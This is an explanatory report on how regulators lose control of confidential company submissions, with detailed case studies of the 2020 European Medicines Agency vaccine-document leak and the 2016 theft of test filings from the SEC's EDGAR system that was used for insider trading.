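# Breaches and leaks of confidential submissions held by regulators

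## What do regulators hold in confidence, and how can they lose control of it?

A confidential submission is information that a company gives a regulator, whether or not it is required to, on the understanding that the regulator will not make it public. Drug agencies, securities regulators, bank supervisors and industrial safety agencies all hold large amounts of this information, and several of them have lost control of some. A breach occurs when someone gains access to the information without authorization, even if they don't copy it. Exfiltration is copying the data out of the system after a breach. A leak is the disclosure of the information to outsiders or to the public, and it can happen without a breach, for example when an official puts the wrong file on a website.

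### Why regulators collect secrets

Regulators judge firms and their products mostly from evidence that only the firms have. Medicines are the clearest case. In the United States, a company that wants to sell a drug must test it and send the results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose physicians, statisticians and chemists review them. The agency's review centre does not test drugs itself, according to the FDA's *Development & Approval Process*, though it does some limited research on quality and safety standards. It generally expects the company to submit results from two well-designed clinical trials, in case chance or bias produced the findings of the first.

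Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson (2004), in *Seeking Truth for Power*, extend the point to regulation in general. The firm is often the best source on how risky its product is, what a remedy would cost and whether a different technology would work. After a run of blowouts in Firestone tyres, the American road safety regulator had to learn how much heat, underinflation, the tyres and the vehicles had each contributed, and the manufacturers' own records were an obvious place to look. Firms gladly share information that flatters them but have reason to withhold the rest. Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson therefore treat information gathering as a strategic game, and they conclude that regulators' need for information justifies some opacity in a process that administrative law otherwise tries to make transparent.

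A promise of secrecy is one of the things a regulator can offer firms, and a breach makes that promise worth less. How much less probably depends on the firm's alternatives, because a company that volunteers information can stop, while one that wants its drug approved has to file even if it distrusts the agency's computer security.

### What the files contain

Commercial secrets are the most familiar kind of confidential information that regulators hold. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) and the heads of the national agencies define commercially confidential information as anything outside the public domain whose disclosure may undermine its owner's economic interest or competitive position. Under their guidance, which EMA adopted in December 2024 (EMA, 2024), details of a manufacturing process may qualify, including the process parameters for making the active substance, the specifications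 for intermediate products and the names of raw material suppliers. The structure of the active substance and the list of what is in the finished medicine do not qualify. A competitor can therefore look up what the drug is, but the details of how to make it at scale are in the regulator's file.

Regulators also hold unreleased earnings, which move share prices. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) receives companies' reports through its electronic filing system, EDGAR, sometimes before the public sees them. The SEC alleges in a civil complaint that a hacker took unpublished results from EDGAR in 2016 and that traders used them ahead of at least 157 earnings announcements. Federal prosecutors also brought criminal charges over thousands of stolen filings, including draft earnings reports, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Ukrainian Nationals Indicted in Computer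 Hacking and Securities Fraud Scheme*. Such figures lose their value to a thief within days or hours, as soon as the company announces them, whereas a manufacturing process can stay valuable for years.

Some submissions describe the submitter's own weaknesses. Under a US anti-terrorism programme for chemical plants, high-risk sites had to send the government an assessment of their vulnerabilities and then a site security plan. The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) requires the plan to address each vulnerability in the assessment and describe the measures against it. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) collected these documents. According to its *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification*, they might describe where the security features are, how the plant ships and receives its dangerous chemicals, and what kinds of fence, lock, alarm and cyber control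 it uses. Together, these details come close to a guide for attacking the plant, and an attack would also harm neighbours who never filed anything.

The file also contains the regulator's own questions, objections and internal emails. *The EMA covid-19 data leak* (2021), an article in the medical journal *The BMJ*, draws on one such email, which a senior EMA official wrote on 23 November 2020 about the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine. The share of intact RNA, the molecule that carries the vaccine's instructions to the body's cells, had fallen from around 78% in the clinical trial batches to 55% in the proposed commercial batches. Nobody yet knew why, or whether it mattered for safety and efficacy. EMA raised two "major objections" with Pfizer, received further information, and authorised the vaccine on 21 December. The agency later told the journal that this information had settled the issue. A regulator's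 working correspondence is unusually easy to misuse because someone who reads only an early email like this one won't see EMA's later conclusion.

AI developers' submissions, including those about frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), can mix several of these kinds of information. Evaluation evidence is the test results, methods, test items and supporting records that a developer or tester offers to show what a model can do and how safe it is. A safeguard is a measure that stops a model from giving dangerous help, such as an output filter or refusal training, which teaches the model to decline certain requests. A write-up of how testers got round a safeguard records a weakness, much as a plant's security plan does, and the test method may also be a trade secret, whether the developer submits it by choice or under a reporting law.

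### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

A regulator's files need integrity and availability as well as confidentiality. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* for federal information security describe confidentiality as keeping to the authorised restrictions on access and disclosure, integrity as guarding against improper modification or destruction, and availability as timely and reliable access.

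Confidentiality, integrity and availability can each fail while the other two hold. Suppose a vaccine file records that 55% of the RNA in a commercial batch is intact. If an intruder copies the file, it is no longer confidential, but the agency's own copy still reads 55% and reviewers can still open it. If a faulty transfer changes the 55 to 75, the file is still confidential and available, but reviewers are now judging the vaccine on a false number. They may never notice, and for patients this could be the worst of the three failures. If the server holding the file breaks down, nobody has read or changed the file, but the review stops until somebody repairs the server.

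The 2020 attack on EMA was mainly a failure of confidentiality. The intruders reached documents belonging to companies through one IT application. EMA reported that it remained fully functional and that its timetable for Covid-19 medicines did not slip, so availability was preserved. The effect on integrity is harder to assess. Some of the documents later appeared online, and EMA announced that the perpetrators had manipulated some of the correspondence before publishing it. EMA later specified that the individual emails were authentic, but that the perpetrators had selected and combined data from different users, made screenshots from several folders and mailboxes, and added their own titles. These notices describe doctored copies in circulation and report no change to the originals in EMA's own systems.

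An agency in that position knows which version is right because it still has the original. Proving this to the public is harder, since the most convincing proof would be to release the confidential document.

### Routes of loss

The systems through which companies file are an obvious target because they hold many firms' secrets in one place and have to accept outside connections. EDGAR is one such system, and CISA's chemical security system was another. In January 2024 an intruder got into the CISA system through an Ivanti Connect Secure appliance, a commercial device for remote access. The intruder installed a webshell, a program for running commands on the device remotely, and used it several times over two days. CISA found no evidence that the intruder had got beyond the device or taken any data, but it warned that unauthorised access to the plants' submissions was possible, so this was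 an intrusion but not a confirmed breach of the submissions.

An intruder who takes over an official's email account can get much of the same material, because officials discuss submissions by email and attach parts of them. The intruder can then read the company's documents alongside the regulator's doubts about them. Encryption in the filing system does not protect copies sent by email.

An employee can leak a document that their job entitles them to read without any breach, so a system that looks for break-ins will not detect the leak. Regulators also hire outside firms to host data, write software or carry out reviews, which puts confidential material on machines the regulator does not run and in front of people it did not recruit. The Ivanti case is a borderline example of this supplier problem, because the agency ran the system but the intruders got in through a product it had bought.

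A regulator can publish confidential material by mistake, with no adversary involved. An official may upload the unredacted version of a report, or cover a passage with a black box without removing the text underneath, which anyone can then copy.

### Lawful disclosure

Regulators also publish parts of confidential files on purpose, which this report does not count as a breach or a leak. EMA's *A common EU approach to data transparency in medicine regulation* describes how European medicines agencies release documents in response to access requests and publish data on their own initiative once they have authorised a medicine. The December 2024 guidance on how they decide applies once the procedure has ended in an approval, a refusal or a withdrawal. A company that wants a passage blacked out must explain how disclosure could "specifically and actually" harm its position, and the agency then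 assesses that explanation. The agency may still release material that passes this test if there is an overriding public interest, but vague appeals to transparency are not enough.

Official disclosure differs from a leak in who decides to release the information, when, and after what examination. In the vaccine case, EMA's public assessment report described the vaccine's quality as "sufficiently consistent and acceptable". The leaked emails gave the RNA integrity percentages, and when *The BMJ* asked regulators what percentage they would accept, the FDA, EMA and Health Canada all answered that the acceptance criteria were confidential. One can reasonably think that the regulators withheld too much. Crommelin, a professor of biopharmaceutics whom the journal interviewed, stressed how limited experience with RNA integrity was, which is some reason to publish the numbers. But an agency that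 withholds too much can decide to release more, and it can hear from the company first. Even after a leak, information can still count as confidential under EMA's guidance if it became public through a breach of the law.

### Duties of secrecy in US and EU law

In the United States, the basic rule is the Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. § 1905, *Disclosure of confidential information generally*, 2021). It makes it a crime for a federal officer or employee to disclose certain information obtained through their duties or a company's filing, to any extent "not authorized by law". The Act covers information about such things as trade secrets, processes, operations, style of work or apparatus, or a firm's income, profits, losses or expenditures. Offenders face a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and also lose their jobs.

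That wording clearly covers manufacturing processes and unreleased profits. A plant's security plan probably counts as information about its operations. A reviewer's doubt is less clearly covered, unless it reveals something about the company's process or finances. The section binds federal staff and a few others, such as private-sector employees on assignment to an agency. It does not mention contractors' staff in general, so a supplier's duty of secrecy may have to rest on its contract or on other laws.

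To convict someone under the Act, the government must prove, among other things, that the defendant was a federal officer or employee and disclosed confidential information, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Protection Of Government Property*, an archived guide for prosecutors. An official who leaves a server unpatched has not obviously disclosed anything. The duty to protect the files comes from title 44 of the U.S. Code, under which the director of the federal budget office oversees agencies' information security and must require protections in proportion to the risk of unauthorised access and the harm it would do. This is usually the relevant duty when an outsider hacks a regulator. Who bears the loss if an agency fails in that duty is a separate question.

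Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (consolidated text, European Union, 2016) forbids members of the Union's institutions and committees, its officials and its other servants from disclosing information covered by professional secrecy, "in particular information about undertakings, their business relations or their cost components". Undertakings are, roughly, businesses. The duty continues after the person leaves the post. The article sets no penalty, and it applies to the Union's own staff, so a separate rule is needed to bind national regulators' employees.

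A directive imposed a duty of secrecy on financial supervisors, and the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Baumeister* (2018) judgment dealt with how far it reached. According to Counsel's *Bundesanstalt für Finanzdienstleistungsaufsicht v Baumeister*, the court held that secrecy covers only the information in a supervisor's file that is not public and whose disclosure would probably harm the firm that supplied it, a third party, or the proper working of supervision. The last ground can cover a regulator's own notes and letters even when no company's trade secret is involved. The American statute has no equivalent wording.

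### The bias in the public record

Nobody has a full list of these losses. The public cases are a biased sample because they leave out breaches that went undetected or that an agency found but did not disclose.

Some of the bias comes from what thieves do with the material. Whoever took the EMA documents sent copies to journalists and put them online, which drew attention to the theft. Trading on stolen earnings data leaves records with brokers. But an intruder who only wants to read a rival's manufacturing process or a plant's security plan has good reason to do nothing visible afterwards. An insider who copies files for a new employer may also leave no trace that anyone thinks to look for.

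Disclosure rules also bias the record of known cases. CISA wrote to the chemical companies out of caution, and also because the number of people and organisations potentially at risk met the legal threshold for a "major incident". A smaller intrusion would not have triggered a notice on that ground. The letter from CISA (2024) is dated 20 June, almost five months after the agency discovered the activity, so at any moment the record is also missing recent cases that agencies are still investigating. Precautionary notices can inflate the record by adding events in which the intruder never opened a submission. A count of known cases therefore cannot show how often regulators lose secrets or which route is the most common.

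## What happened when the European Medicines Agency was hacked in 2020?

In late 2020, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) was reviewing the first Covid-19 vaccines, including the one from Pfizer and BioNTech. Hackers broke into its systems and took documents from those reviews, some of which later appeared online and in journalists' inboxes. The public account comes mainly from EMA's short updates, press investigations of the leaked files, and one newspaper report with unnamed sources.

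### From the attack to the leak

The date of the attack is uncertain. The Management Board's assessment in EMA's *Annual activity report 2021* (2022) refers to a cyberattack "of 1 December 2020". But on 10 December Emer Cooke, the head of EMA, told a committee of the European Parliament that the attack had taken place "over the last couple of weeks", according to Medical Xpress' *Cyberattack 'won't affect vaccine delivery timeline'* (2020). That would put the start in late November. The two accounts can both be right if EMA noticed the intrusion on 1 December, but the board does not explain the date.

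EMA disclosed the attack on 9 December in *Cyberattack on the European Medicines Agency*, a notice of a few lines that confirmed an investigation but gave no details. BioNTech said the same day, in its *Statement Regarding Cyber Attack on European Medicines Agency* (2020), that EMA had just told it someone had unlawfully accessed documents from the vaccine's regulatory submission on an EMA server. The intruders had not breached BioNTech's or Pfizer's systems, and BioNTech knew of no trial participant who had been identified through the data. If the board's date is right, eight days passed between the attack and the notice to BioNTech.

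EMA released details gradually over the following weeks. On 11 December, according to SecurityWeek's *Hackers publish COVID-19 vaccine data stolen from EU medicines agency*, it described the loss as "a limited number of documents belonging to third parties". EMA had also hired a specialist firm to help with the investigation and new security measures. Later in December, the agency announced that the breach had affected a single IT application and that the intruders had mainly wanted data on Covid-19 medicines and vaccines, according to Reuters' *Cyberattack limited to one IT application*. EMA did not name the companies concerned, but Moderna acknowledged that its vaccine submission was also affected, as Mezher (2021) reported in *Cyberattack*.

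EMA authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 21 December. The agency later confirmed that some of the stolen documents were online. *Documents leaked to the internet in wake of EMA cyberattack* (Oakes, 2021) dates this confirmation to 12 January 2021. In this fourth update, EMA still mentioned only documents belonging to third parties. Three days later, it added that the leak included its own confidential emails from November about the evaluation of Covid-19 vaccines.

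None of EMA's December updates had mentioned emails, so the public learned that the regulator's own correspondence had been taken only after it appeared online. EMA may not have known earlier, or it may have kept quiet to protect the police investigation, and it may have told the companies more in private. Still, a company that heard only that "documents" had been accessed would probably have thought of its own submission, not of EMA's internal emails about it.

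### What "manipulated" meant

EMA's statement of 15 January also contained the case's best-known claim, that the perpetrators had "manipulated" some of the correspondence before publishing it "in a way which could undermine trust in vaccines". The statement gave no example. The next day, *Hackers 'manipulated' stolen COVID vaccine papers* (2021), by the German broadcaster DW, reported that the hackers had altered the documents. *Pfizer/BioNTech vaccine data modification and leak (2020)*, an entry in an online reference work on cyber law from CCDCOE, a research centre linked to NATO, mentions the alteration in its title. A reader of either would reasonably assume that somebody had forged emails or changed the numbers in them.

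According to EMA's sixth update, the individual emails were authentic, but the perpetrators had manipulated the material by selecting and combining emails and adding titles. *Hack & Leak EMA ondermijnt vertrouwen Nederlanders in vaccins vooralsnog niet* ("EMA hack and leak not undermining Dutch trust in vaccines for now"), an undated analysis by the Dutch Ministry of Health, dates the update to 25 January.

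In an invented example, one manager writes on a Monday that the data on a vaccine are not good enough yet. On Thursday another manager, discussing a different matter, writes that Brussels wants a decision before Christmas. Somebody puts screenshots of the two emails side by side under a title about EMA giving in to pressure. Every sentence in the emails is genuine, but the reader thinks they are following an exchange that never took place. An electronic signature on each email, one possible remedy against forgery, would not expose this.

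EMA did not completely rule out forgery. It said that individual emails were authentic, but the leak also contained reports and presentations. It also said that some documents had not appeared in their complete, original form, so pages or passages may have been missing. But it did not report any changed figures or invented messages, so the belief that the hackers forged data goes beyond what the agency claimed.

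Outsiders had little chance to check EMA's claim that the perpetrators had manipulated the documents. When Follow the Money, a Dutch investigative journalism platform, asked how they had done so, it found EMA's press office reticent and inconsistent. According to the Dutch Ministry of Health's summary of the platform's account, EMA refused to provide proof and pointed to the police investigation, which may well have been a good reason. But "manipulated" suggests forgery, and EMA took ten days to explain that the emails were real. Anyone inclined to distrust the agency could conclude that it had been trying to discredit embarrassing material. EMA would have done better to give the more exact description first, if it already knew enough to do so.

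### What the files contained

By late January, about 20 documents totalling some 900 pages had been published, according to Follow the Money's count in the Dutch Ministry of Health analysis. They included emails from EMA's most senior managers, confidential reports by its scientific staff and presentations from Pfizer and BioNTech, all from the second half of November 2020. *The BMJ* put the published material at more than 40 megabytes. It had appeared on the dark web, which can only be reached with special software. Anonymous senders also emailed copies to journalists and academics around the world, including *The BMJ*, and most attempts to engage with them failed.

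*The EMA covid-19 data leak*, the journal's investigation by the journalist Serena Tinari, focuses on the vaccine's quality, and especially on the email of 23 November about the fall in intact RNA from around 78% to 55%. EMA's reviewers were worried about "truncated and modified mRNA species" in the finished product, meaning strands that had broken or changed. Tinari quotes Daan Crommelin and colleagues, who wrote in a review article that even slight damage anywhere along a strand can severely slow or stop the cell's production of the protein it encodes. The share of intact RNA is thus a rough guide to how much of a dose can work.

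The same leak contained a more hopeful email, written two days later. The writer cited an unnamed source in the United States who said the latest batches were "back at around 70-75%", and was "cautiously optimistic" that more data could settle the matter. EMA had many other questions for Pfizer besides its two "major objections".

*Le Monde*, which also had the documents, published different figures. L'Indipendente's *Un'inchiesta di Le Monde svela le pressioni subite dall'EMA* (2021), an Italian summary, gives 69% to 81% intact RNA for the vaccines used in the trials and an average of 59% for the commercial batches. These figures are consistent with *The BMJ*'s, because its 78% lies within the range for the trial vaccines and batches that average 59% can easily include some at 55%. The Italian summary attributes the difference between trial and commercial vaccines to changes in the manufacturing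 process, which the company probably had to make to produce commercial quantities.

Other emails concerned politics. On 19 November Noel Wathion, EMA's deputy director, warned fellow managers of "political fallout" if Europe approved the vaccine much later than Britain and the United States, according to NL Times' *EMA pressured to approve first Covid vaccine quickly* (2021), a report on Follow the Money's findings. EMA still had questions about the vaccine's purity then. The European Commission replied that the discussions had never interfered with the integrity of EMA's mission, L'Indipendente reports.

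The email is good evidence that a senior official felt pressure over timing, but much weaker evidence that the pressure changed anything. Follow the Money did not claim that it had. According to the Dutch Ministry of Health summary, Follow the Money acknowledges that the documents do not show whether questions went unanswered or whether the alleged pressure affected the length of the review.

### How a true but partial record misleads

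The leaked correspondence dates from November, and EMA authorised the vaccine four weeks after the 23 November email about 55% intact RNA. A regulator's emails in the middle of a review are largely about problems, because reviewers are looking for them. Someone who reads that email and knows that EMA approved the vaccine before Christmas will naturally infer that the approved vaccine had 55% intact RNA.

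That inference is probably wrong, and the email of 25 November is already evidence against it. Health Canada, which had reviewed the vaccine alongside EMA and the FDA, later told *The BMJ* that Pfizer had investigated the cause and changed its processes, which brought RNA integrity back into line with the clinical trial batches. The three agencies then concluded that they had no concerns about RNA integrity or any other product specification.

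The 55% figure is also hard to interpret without context. The relevant comparison is with the batches used in the clinical trials, which had around 78% integrity. Both figures look low next to conventional small-molecule drugs, in which the integrity of the active ingredient is typically close to 100%, Crommelin told the journal. Because the regulators kept their minimum confidential, outsiders could not tell how far below it 55% fell.

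The story lost more of its context as others retold it. Tinari's article is about "proposed commercial batches". The BMJ's press release, *Findings highlight the fragilities of the manufacturing process*, opens with "some early commercial batches". The Brussels Times then wrote of early batches of the vaccine, "the first to be approved in Europe". Nobody altered a figure, but a reader of the last version could easily believe a claim Tinari did not make, that the first Europeans to be vaccinated had received weak doses.

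### Why *The BMJ* published

The journal justified publication by pointing to gaps in the official record. EMA's public assessment report described the vaccine's quality as acceptable, but Tinari found it unclear how the company had satisfied the agency's concerns. According to Crommelin and colleagues, there was not yet any specific regulatory guidance for mRNA vaccines. RNA instability affects Moderna's and CureVac's vaccines as well as Pfizer's, and Tinari thought clinicians had paid it little attention.

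She also asked all three companies what percentage they would accept, and none gave a figure. Pfizer also declined to discuss the cause of the low readings, which left open whether they could recur. It stressed that the Paul Ehrlich Institute in Germany tests every batch before release. EMA had similarly said in its sixth update that an official laboratory in a member state independently checks each batch.

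EMA told *The BMJ* that the amounts of truncated RNA, and of any protein made from it, would be too low to be a safety risk. It did not comment on how truncated RNA might affect efficacy, although the email of 23 November had raised both safety and efficacy. This omission is the strongest point in the journal's favour, because doctors about to recommend the vaccine had a legitimate interest in the answer. Tinari also asked whether the episode had been a near miss, a manufacturing failure that regulators only just caught, and concluded that this was unclear. The documents do not support a stronger conclusion.

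*The BMJ* printed both leaked readings, the bad one and the better one from two days later. It also asked the regulators for comment and reported that EMA considered the issue resolved, which emails from November could not have shown. A careful reader would have learned more from the article than from the public assessment report alone. But the journal could do this only because someone had stolen the files, and it had no control over what the thieves had left out.

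Whether the leak damaged public trust is uncertain. The Dutch Ministry of Health analysis, apparently written around the end of January 2021, found that the story had made the news but attracted little attention outside conspiracy theorists and vaccine sceptics, who eagerly shared reports about it but not the documents themselves. Surveys at the time showed that Dutch people were becoming more willing to be vaccinated. The analyst thought it too early to rule out an effect, and thought the hackers might release more around the time EMA approved the AstraZeneca vaccine. The analysis covers one country over a few weeks, before *The BMJ*'s article came out. Willingness to be vaccinated could also have risen despite a small loss of trust, if good news outweighed it.

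### Who did it

On 6 March 2021 the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported that a Russian intelligence agency and Chinese spies had attacked EMA. Reuters' *Russian, Chinese hackers targeted Europe drug regulator* (2021) attributes the claim to unnamed sources close to the investigation.

The newspaper's sources described two intrusions, according to Gizmodo's *Chinese and Russian Hackers Reportedly Stole Vaccine Data from European Drug Regulator*. Chinese hackers reportedly got in through a German university in the first half of 2020. Russian hackers followed later that year and stole the documents that ended up online. They reportedly exploited weaknesses in EMA's two-step login, which asks for a second proof of identity besides a password, and had access for more than a month. They seem to have been mainly interested in who was buying the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine and in what quantities.

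Access for over a month would explain how the intruders could collect emails from different days in November, but it is longer than the "couple of weeks" Cooke gave. EMA's updates and its reports on 2021 describe only one attack, so the newspaper's sources are the only evidence for the earlier Chinese intrusion. An interest in orders and deliveries also fits poorly with a leak about RNA quality and political pressure. An intelligence service could have broken in to learn about orders and deliveries, then leaked the other material because it was embarrassing, but that is a guess.

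The Dutch Ministry of Health analysis, written before the newspaper's report, had left open who was responsible. Its author thought that discrediting authorities would suit a state, and that the perpetrators were probably not after money, or not only money. Press speculation about Russia had relied partly on the documents' appearance on RuTor, a Russian website. This is weak evidence, since people from anywhere can use such a site.

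Later accounts can make the attribution look better established than it is. The CCDCOE entry lists Russian and Chinese intelligence agencies as the suspects, but its source for this is Reuters' report on *de Volkskrant*, so it is not separate evidence. Citing the newspaper, the entry adds that the intruders sent selected EMA employees emails that appeared to come from colleagues and that installed software to intercept email traffic. The entry is marked as under construction and contains at least one error. It says EMA informed Pfizer and BioNTech only after the leak, but BioNTech announced on 9 December that EMA had told it that day.

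Gizmodo reports that EMA declined to comment on the newspaper's claims and referred to the criminal investigation. EMA's *2021 annual report* describes the agency's work with the Dutch police, the EU's computer emergency team and Europol, the EU's law enforcement agency. Its account of the attack names no suspect and mentions no arrest or charge. The claim that Russia and China were responsible therefore still rests on unnamed sources.

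### What EMA changed, and what it has not disclosed

After the attack, EMA immediately added security measures and had a specialist company assess them. According to EMA, it then began revising its information security strategy, with a three-year plan for improvements. Some of the accessed documents contained personal data, so the agency notified the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU bodies handle such data. It also granted every request from people to see the data it held on them.

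The annual report does not specify the new security measures. Some vagueness is sensible, since a detailed list would help future attackers, but without those details a company deciding how far to trust EMA cannot tell whether the agency has fixed the login weakness that *de Volkskrant* reported, or whether that weakness existed. An independent audit of EU bodies as a group, the European Court of Auditors' *Cybersecurity of EU institutions, bodies and agencies* (2022), judged their overall preparedness inadequate to the threats.

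EMA had held cybersecurity insurance since 2019 and recovered everything it had spent because of the attack. The annual report does not give the amount or estimate what the breach cost the companies. The security researcher Hyppönen (2020), in *Mikko Hyppönen comment*, pointed out that BioNTech could defend its research on its own systems but could not protect it once it was with the regulator.

EMA also does not name the IT application in its updates or annual report. The screenshots of several mailboxes and the reported interception of emails suggest that it may have been the email system, but it could also have been a document system that stored copies of emails. The agency calls the number of third-party documents "limited" without giving a figure. The published files were only part of what the intruders took, as the Dutch Ministry of Health analysis noted, so whoever holds the rest may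 still be able to release it.

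## How did traders profit from files stolen from the SEC in 2016?

The hackers who got into EDGAR, the SEC's filing system, allegedly passed what they found to stock traders for a share of the profits. The public account comes mostly from the SEC's civil complaint, the federal indictment and a long press investigation, so much of it is still allegation.

### Test filings

Public companies in the United States must keep investors informed, largely by filing reports on EDGAR, the SEC's electronic filing system. EDGAR processes more than 1.7 million filings a year, according to MeriTalk. A company can first send a test filing to check whether the system will accept the real one. The SEC does not intend to publish test filings.

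A test filing doesn't need real figures, but some companies included real quarterly results they had not yet released, as the SEC (2019) acknowledged when it announced its charges. They probably did this for convenience. By the time a company runs the test, its report is finished, and testing that report is the surest way to find out whether it will go through. Substituting invented numbers would take work and make the test document slightly different from the real one.

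The SEC was therefore holding confidential information it had not asked for. When its enforcement lawyers first heard in 2017 that someone had stolen unpublished earnings from EDGAR, they struggled to believe it. They insisted that the agency took care not to keep price-sensitive information, according to Bloomberg's *The SEC Got Hacked* (2025), which draws on interviews with officials, defendants and one of the hackers.

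### One trade, minute by minute

According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2019), Oleksandr Ieremenko, a hacker living in Kyiv, and others working with him obtained thousands of test filings between May and October 2016. He allegedly bypassed EDGAR's authentication controls, moved around inside the system and extracted the files. The U.S. Department of Justice, which charged Ieremenko and another Ukrainian, Artem Radchenko, alleges that the hackers copied the files to a server in Lithuania.

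In one theft described in the indictment, the hackers copied a test filing within six minutes of "Public Company 1" uploading it at 3:32 p.m. on 19 May 2016. Between 3:42 and 3:59, a conspirator bought about $2.4 million of the company's shares, finishing just before the stock market closed at 4:00. At 4:02 the company published its second-quarter results and said it expected record earnings for the year. The conspirator sold all the shares over the next day and made more than $270,000, a return of about 11%.

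Traders could profit from the stolen file for only half an hour, until the company announced its earnings at 4:02. Somebody must have been reading new test filings almost as they arrived, with a trader ready to act. No regulator could have noticed the theft, worked out which company it affected and warned anyone in that time. A regulator can therefore protect unreleased earnings only by keeping thieves out or by not holding the file.

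The SEC's complaint alleges profits of at least $4.1 million across at least 157 earnings releases. That averages about $26,000 a release, roughly a tenth of what the trade of 19 May made. Most individual bets were smaller. The complaint gives the number of occasions on which each of the eight accused traders and trading firms traded, from about 18 for two of them to about 121 for Andrey Sarafanov, a Russian. These add up to some 500 occasions, with an average profit of around $8,000. The tallies overlap a little because one of the traders owned one of the firms.

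The traders could also profit from bad news by selling short, which means borrowing shares, selling them and buying them back after the price falls. Contracts for difference, also described in the complaint, pay out on a share's price movement without the trader owning the share. The people who lost money were mostly strangers who took the other side of these trades, such as the shareholders who sold to the conspirator at 3:50 p.m. on 19 May without knowing what the company was about to announce.

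The $4.1 million is a minimum, and the true figure may be far higher. Bloomberg reports that Ukrainian police tapped Radchenko's phone and identified six businessmen in Russia and Ukraine who were buying the filings. On the calls, the hackers complained that their customers were making tens of millions of dollars while they themselves got a few hundred thousand, though hackers who feel underpaid have reason to exaggerate what their customers earn. Investigators could not find those trades. Informants told them that the buyers had learned to stay out of American markets and trade derivatives through foreign brokers, so the SEC may have caught mainly the people who were easiest to catch.

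### From newswires to EDGAR

Ieremenko already faced charges for a similar scheme when he allegedly broke into EDGAR. In August 2015 the SEC (2015) charged him and 31 others over the theft of press releases from newswires, the services that distribute companies' announcements. Hackers stole more than 100,000 releases over about five years, according to a related SEC complaint, and the alleged profits exceeded $100 million. On 1 May 2013 one newswire received a company's profit warning 36 minutes before releasing it. Traders started betting against the shares ten minutes after the newswire received the warning and made $511,000.

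Most of the traders in the EDGAR complaint had allegedly also traded on the newswire material. After the authorities shut that scheme down, the hackers "moved on to an even more ambitious target", according to BenefitsPRO's *SEC sues team of hackers over 2016 Edgar database breach* (2019).

The case only partly supports the idea that attackers go to whichever holder is least secure. An earnings report passes through several hands before the public sees it, and when the hackers lost access to one holder, they went to another. But nobody has published a comparison of how secure the newswires and EDGAR were in 2016. The hackers may have picked the SEC because so many companies file there, or because Ieremenko happened to discover the test filings. He also kept trying to get back in after the SEC closed the hole in October 2016, according to Nextgov's *SEC charges nine in 2016 EDGAR hack, insider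 trading scheme*. Someone looking only for the least secure holder would have moved on, though Ieremenko may have been trying other places at the same time.

EDGAR wasn't obviously the most profitable target. Averaged over time, the newswire scheme allegedly made about $20 million a year, while the EDGAR scheme allegedly made about $4 million in six months. I wouldn't rely on these figures, because they cover different numbers of traders and only the trades that investigators could trace.

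A later case involved filing agents, which many companies pay to prepare and submit their EDGAR reports. Between 2018 and 2020, a group around Vladislav Kliushin, a Russian, allegedly traded on earnings information stolen from such agents. The SEC (2025) calls it an $80 million scheme and obtained a final judgment against him in May 2025. Its analysts noticed that the group's trades clustered around companies that used the hacked agents. In its complaint, the SEC puts the odds of this happening by chance at less than one in a trillion.

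Even a perfectly secure EDGAR would not have protected those companies, because the thieves took the earnings before they reached it. Some thieves may not need to hack anything. The Deep Dive (2025) reports that federal prosecutors charged two EDGAR operators, who probably worked at a firm that prepares filings, with buying shares in four companies ahead of merger announcements. A regulator that collects unpublished results adds another place to steal them from, so better security there reduces the total risk but does not eliminate it.

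### Eleven months before the public knew

The SEC's IT staff found the intrusion in October 2016. According to Bloomberg, they noticed connections from eastern European internet addresses to parts of EDGAR that should have been off limits, then identified and fixed the flaw. An unnamed source told Treasury & Risk that a routine maintenance check showed how long the intruders might have had access. IT managers saw no evidence that anyone had reached non-public information, and the SEC told no one outside the agency.

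Separately, the SEC's Market Abuse Unit was investigating the same crime through trading activity. Its analysts had seen brokerage accounts in Russia, Ukraine and the United States make unusually successful trades shortly before earnings announcements. In early 2017 the head of the unit told a federal prosecutor that it was happening again. Investigators asked the newswires, which had been hacked before, but they insisted that nobody had hacked them this time. The analysts therefore suspected a theft but did not know of an intrusion that could explain it. The SEC's IT staff knew about an intrusion but had not linked it to any theft.

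According to Bloomberg, it took an informant to connect the trading to the theft. Olga Kuprina, a Ukrainian hacker who had worked for Radchenko and fallen out with him, contacted the US Secret Service in spring 2017 and handed over notes and stolen files. She had an obvious grudge, but the SEC's IT staff corroborated her account after four months. A prosecutor recalls having to send them back to look again. When the SEC filed charges, it credited its own analysis of the trading and didn't mention her. Both accounts can be right, since the SEC could have identified suspects from the trading data without learning where they got their information.

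The SEC says it discovered the trading link in August 2017. It made the breach public on Wednesday 20 September, a date inferred from Treasury & Risk's *Edgar Hack Threatens U.S. Market Transparency* (2017). Its statement, quoted in The Register's *SEC 'fesses to security breach* (2017), described a flaw in the test filing component that the agency had "patched promptly after discovery". The SEC also said it did not believe the intruders had reached personal data. Within two weeks it had to correct this, because one of the stolen test filings contained personal information about two people, as Mutual Fund Directors Forum's *Clayton Provides Update on Hack* (2017) reports. The correction suggests that the agency did not yet know what was in the files when it first described the loss.

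Charges followed on 15 January 2019, some 27 months after the IT staff had found the intrusion.

It is also unclear when the thefts stopped. According to Nextgov, the SEC acknowledged later attempts in its complaint but concluded that none "appear to have led to access to test filings containing nonpublic material". The indictment alleges that the hackers infected several SEC computers and used them to steal information that might help them get back in. Kuprina told Bloomberg that she downloaded dozens of documents with unpublished market-moving information between October 2016 and March 2017. If she took them from somewhere other than the test filing area, the SEC's statement could be literally true but misleading.

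### Why nobody raised the alarm

Jay Clayton, who became the SEC's chairman in 2017, asked the agency's Inspector General for a review three days after the announcement. The resulting report, *Evaluation of the EDGAR System's Governance and Incident Handling Processes* (2018), made 14 recommendations, and the SEC accepted all of them. The Inspector General did not publish the findings on the intrusion. According to Bloomberg, the public summary states that EDGAR "lacked adequate governance" and that the agency needed to handle incidents better. People who have read the full report describe it as highly critical. The SEC refused to release even a redacted copy.

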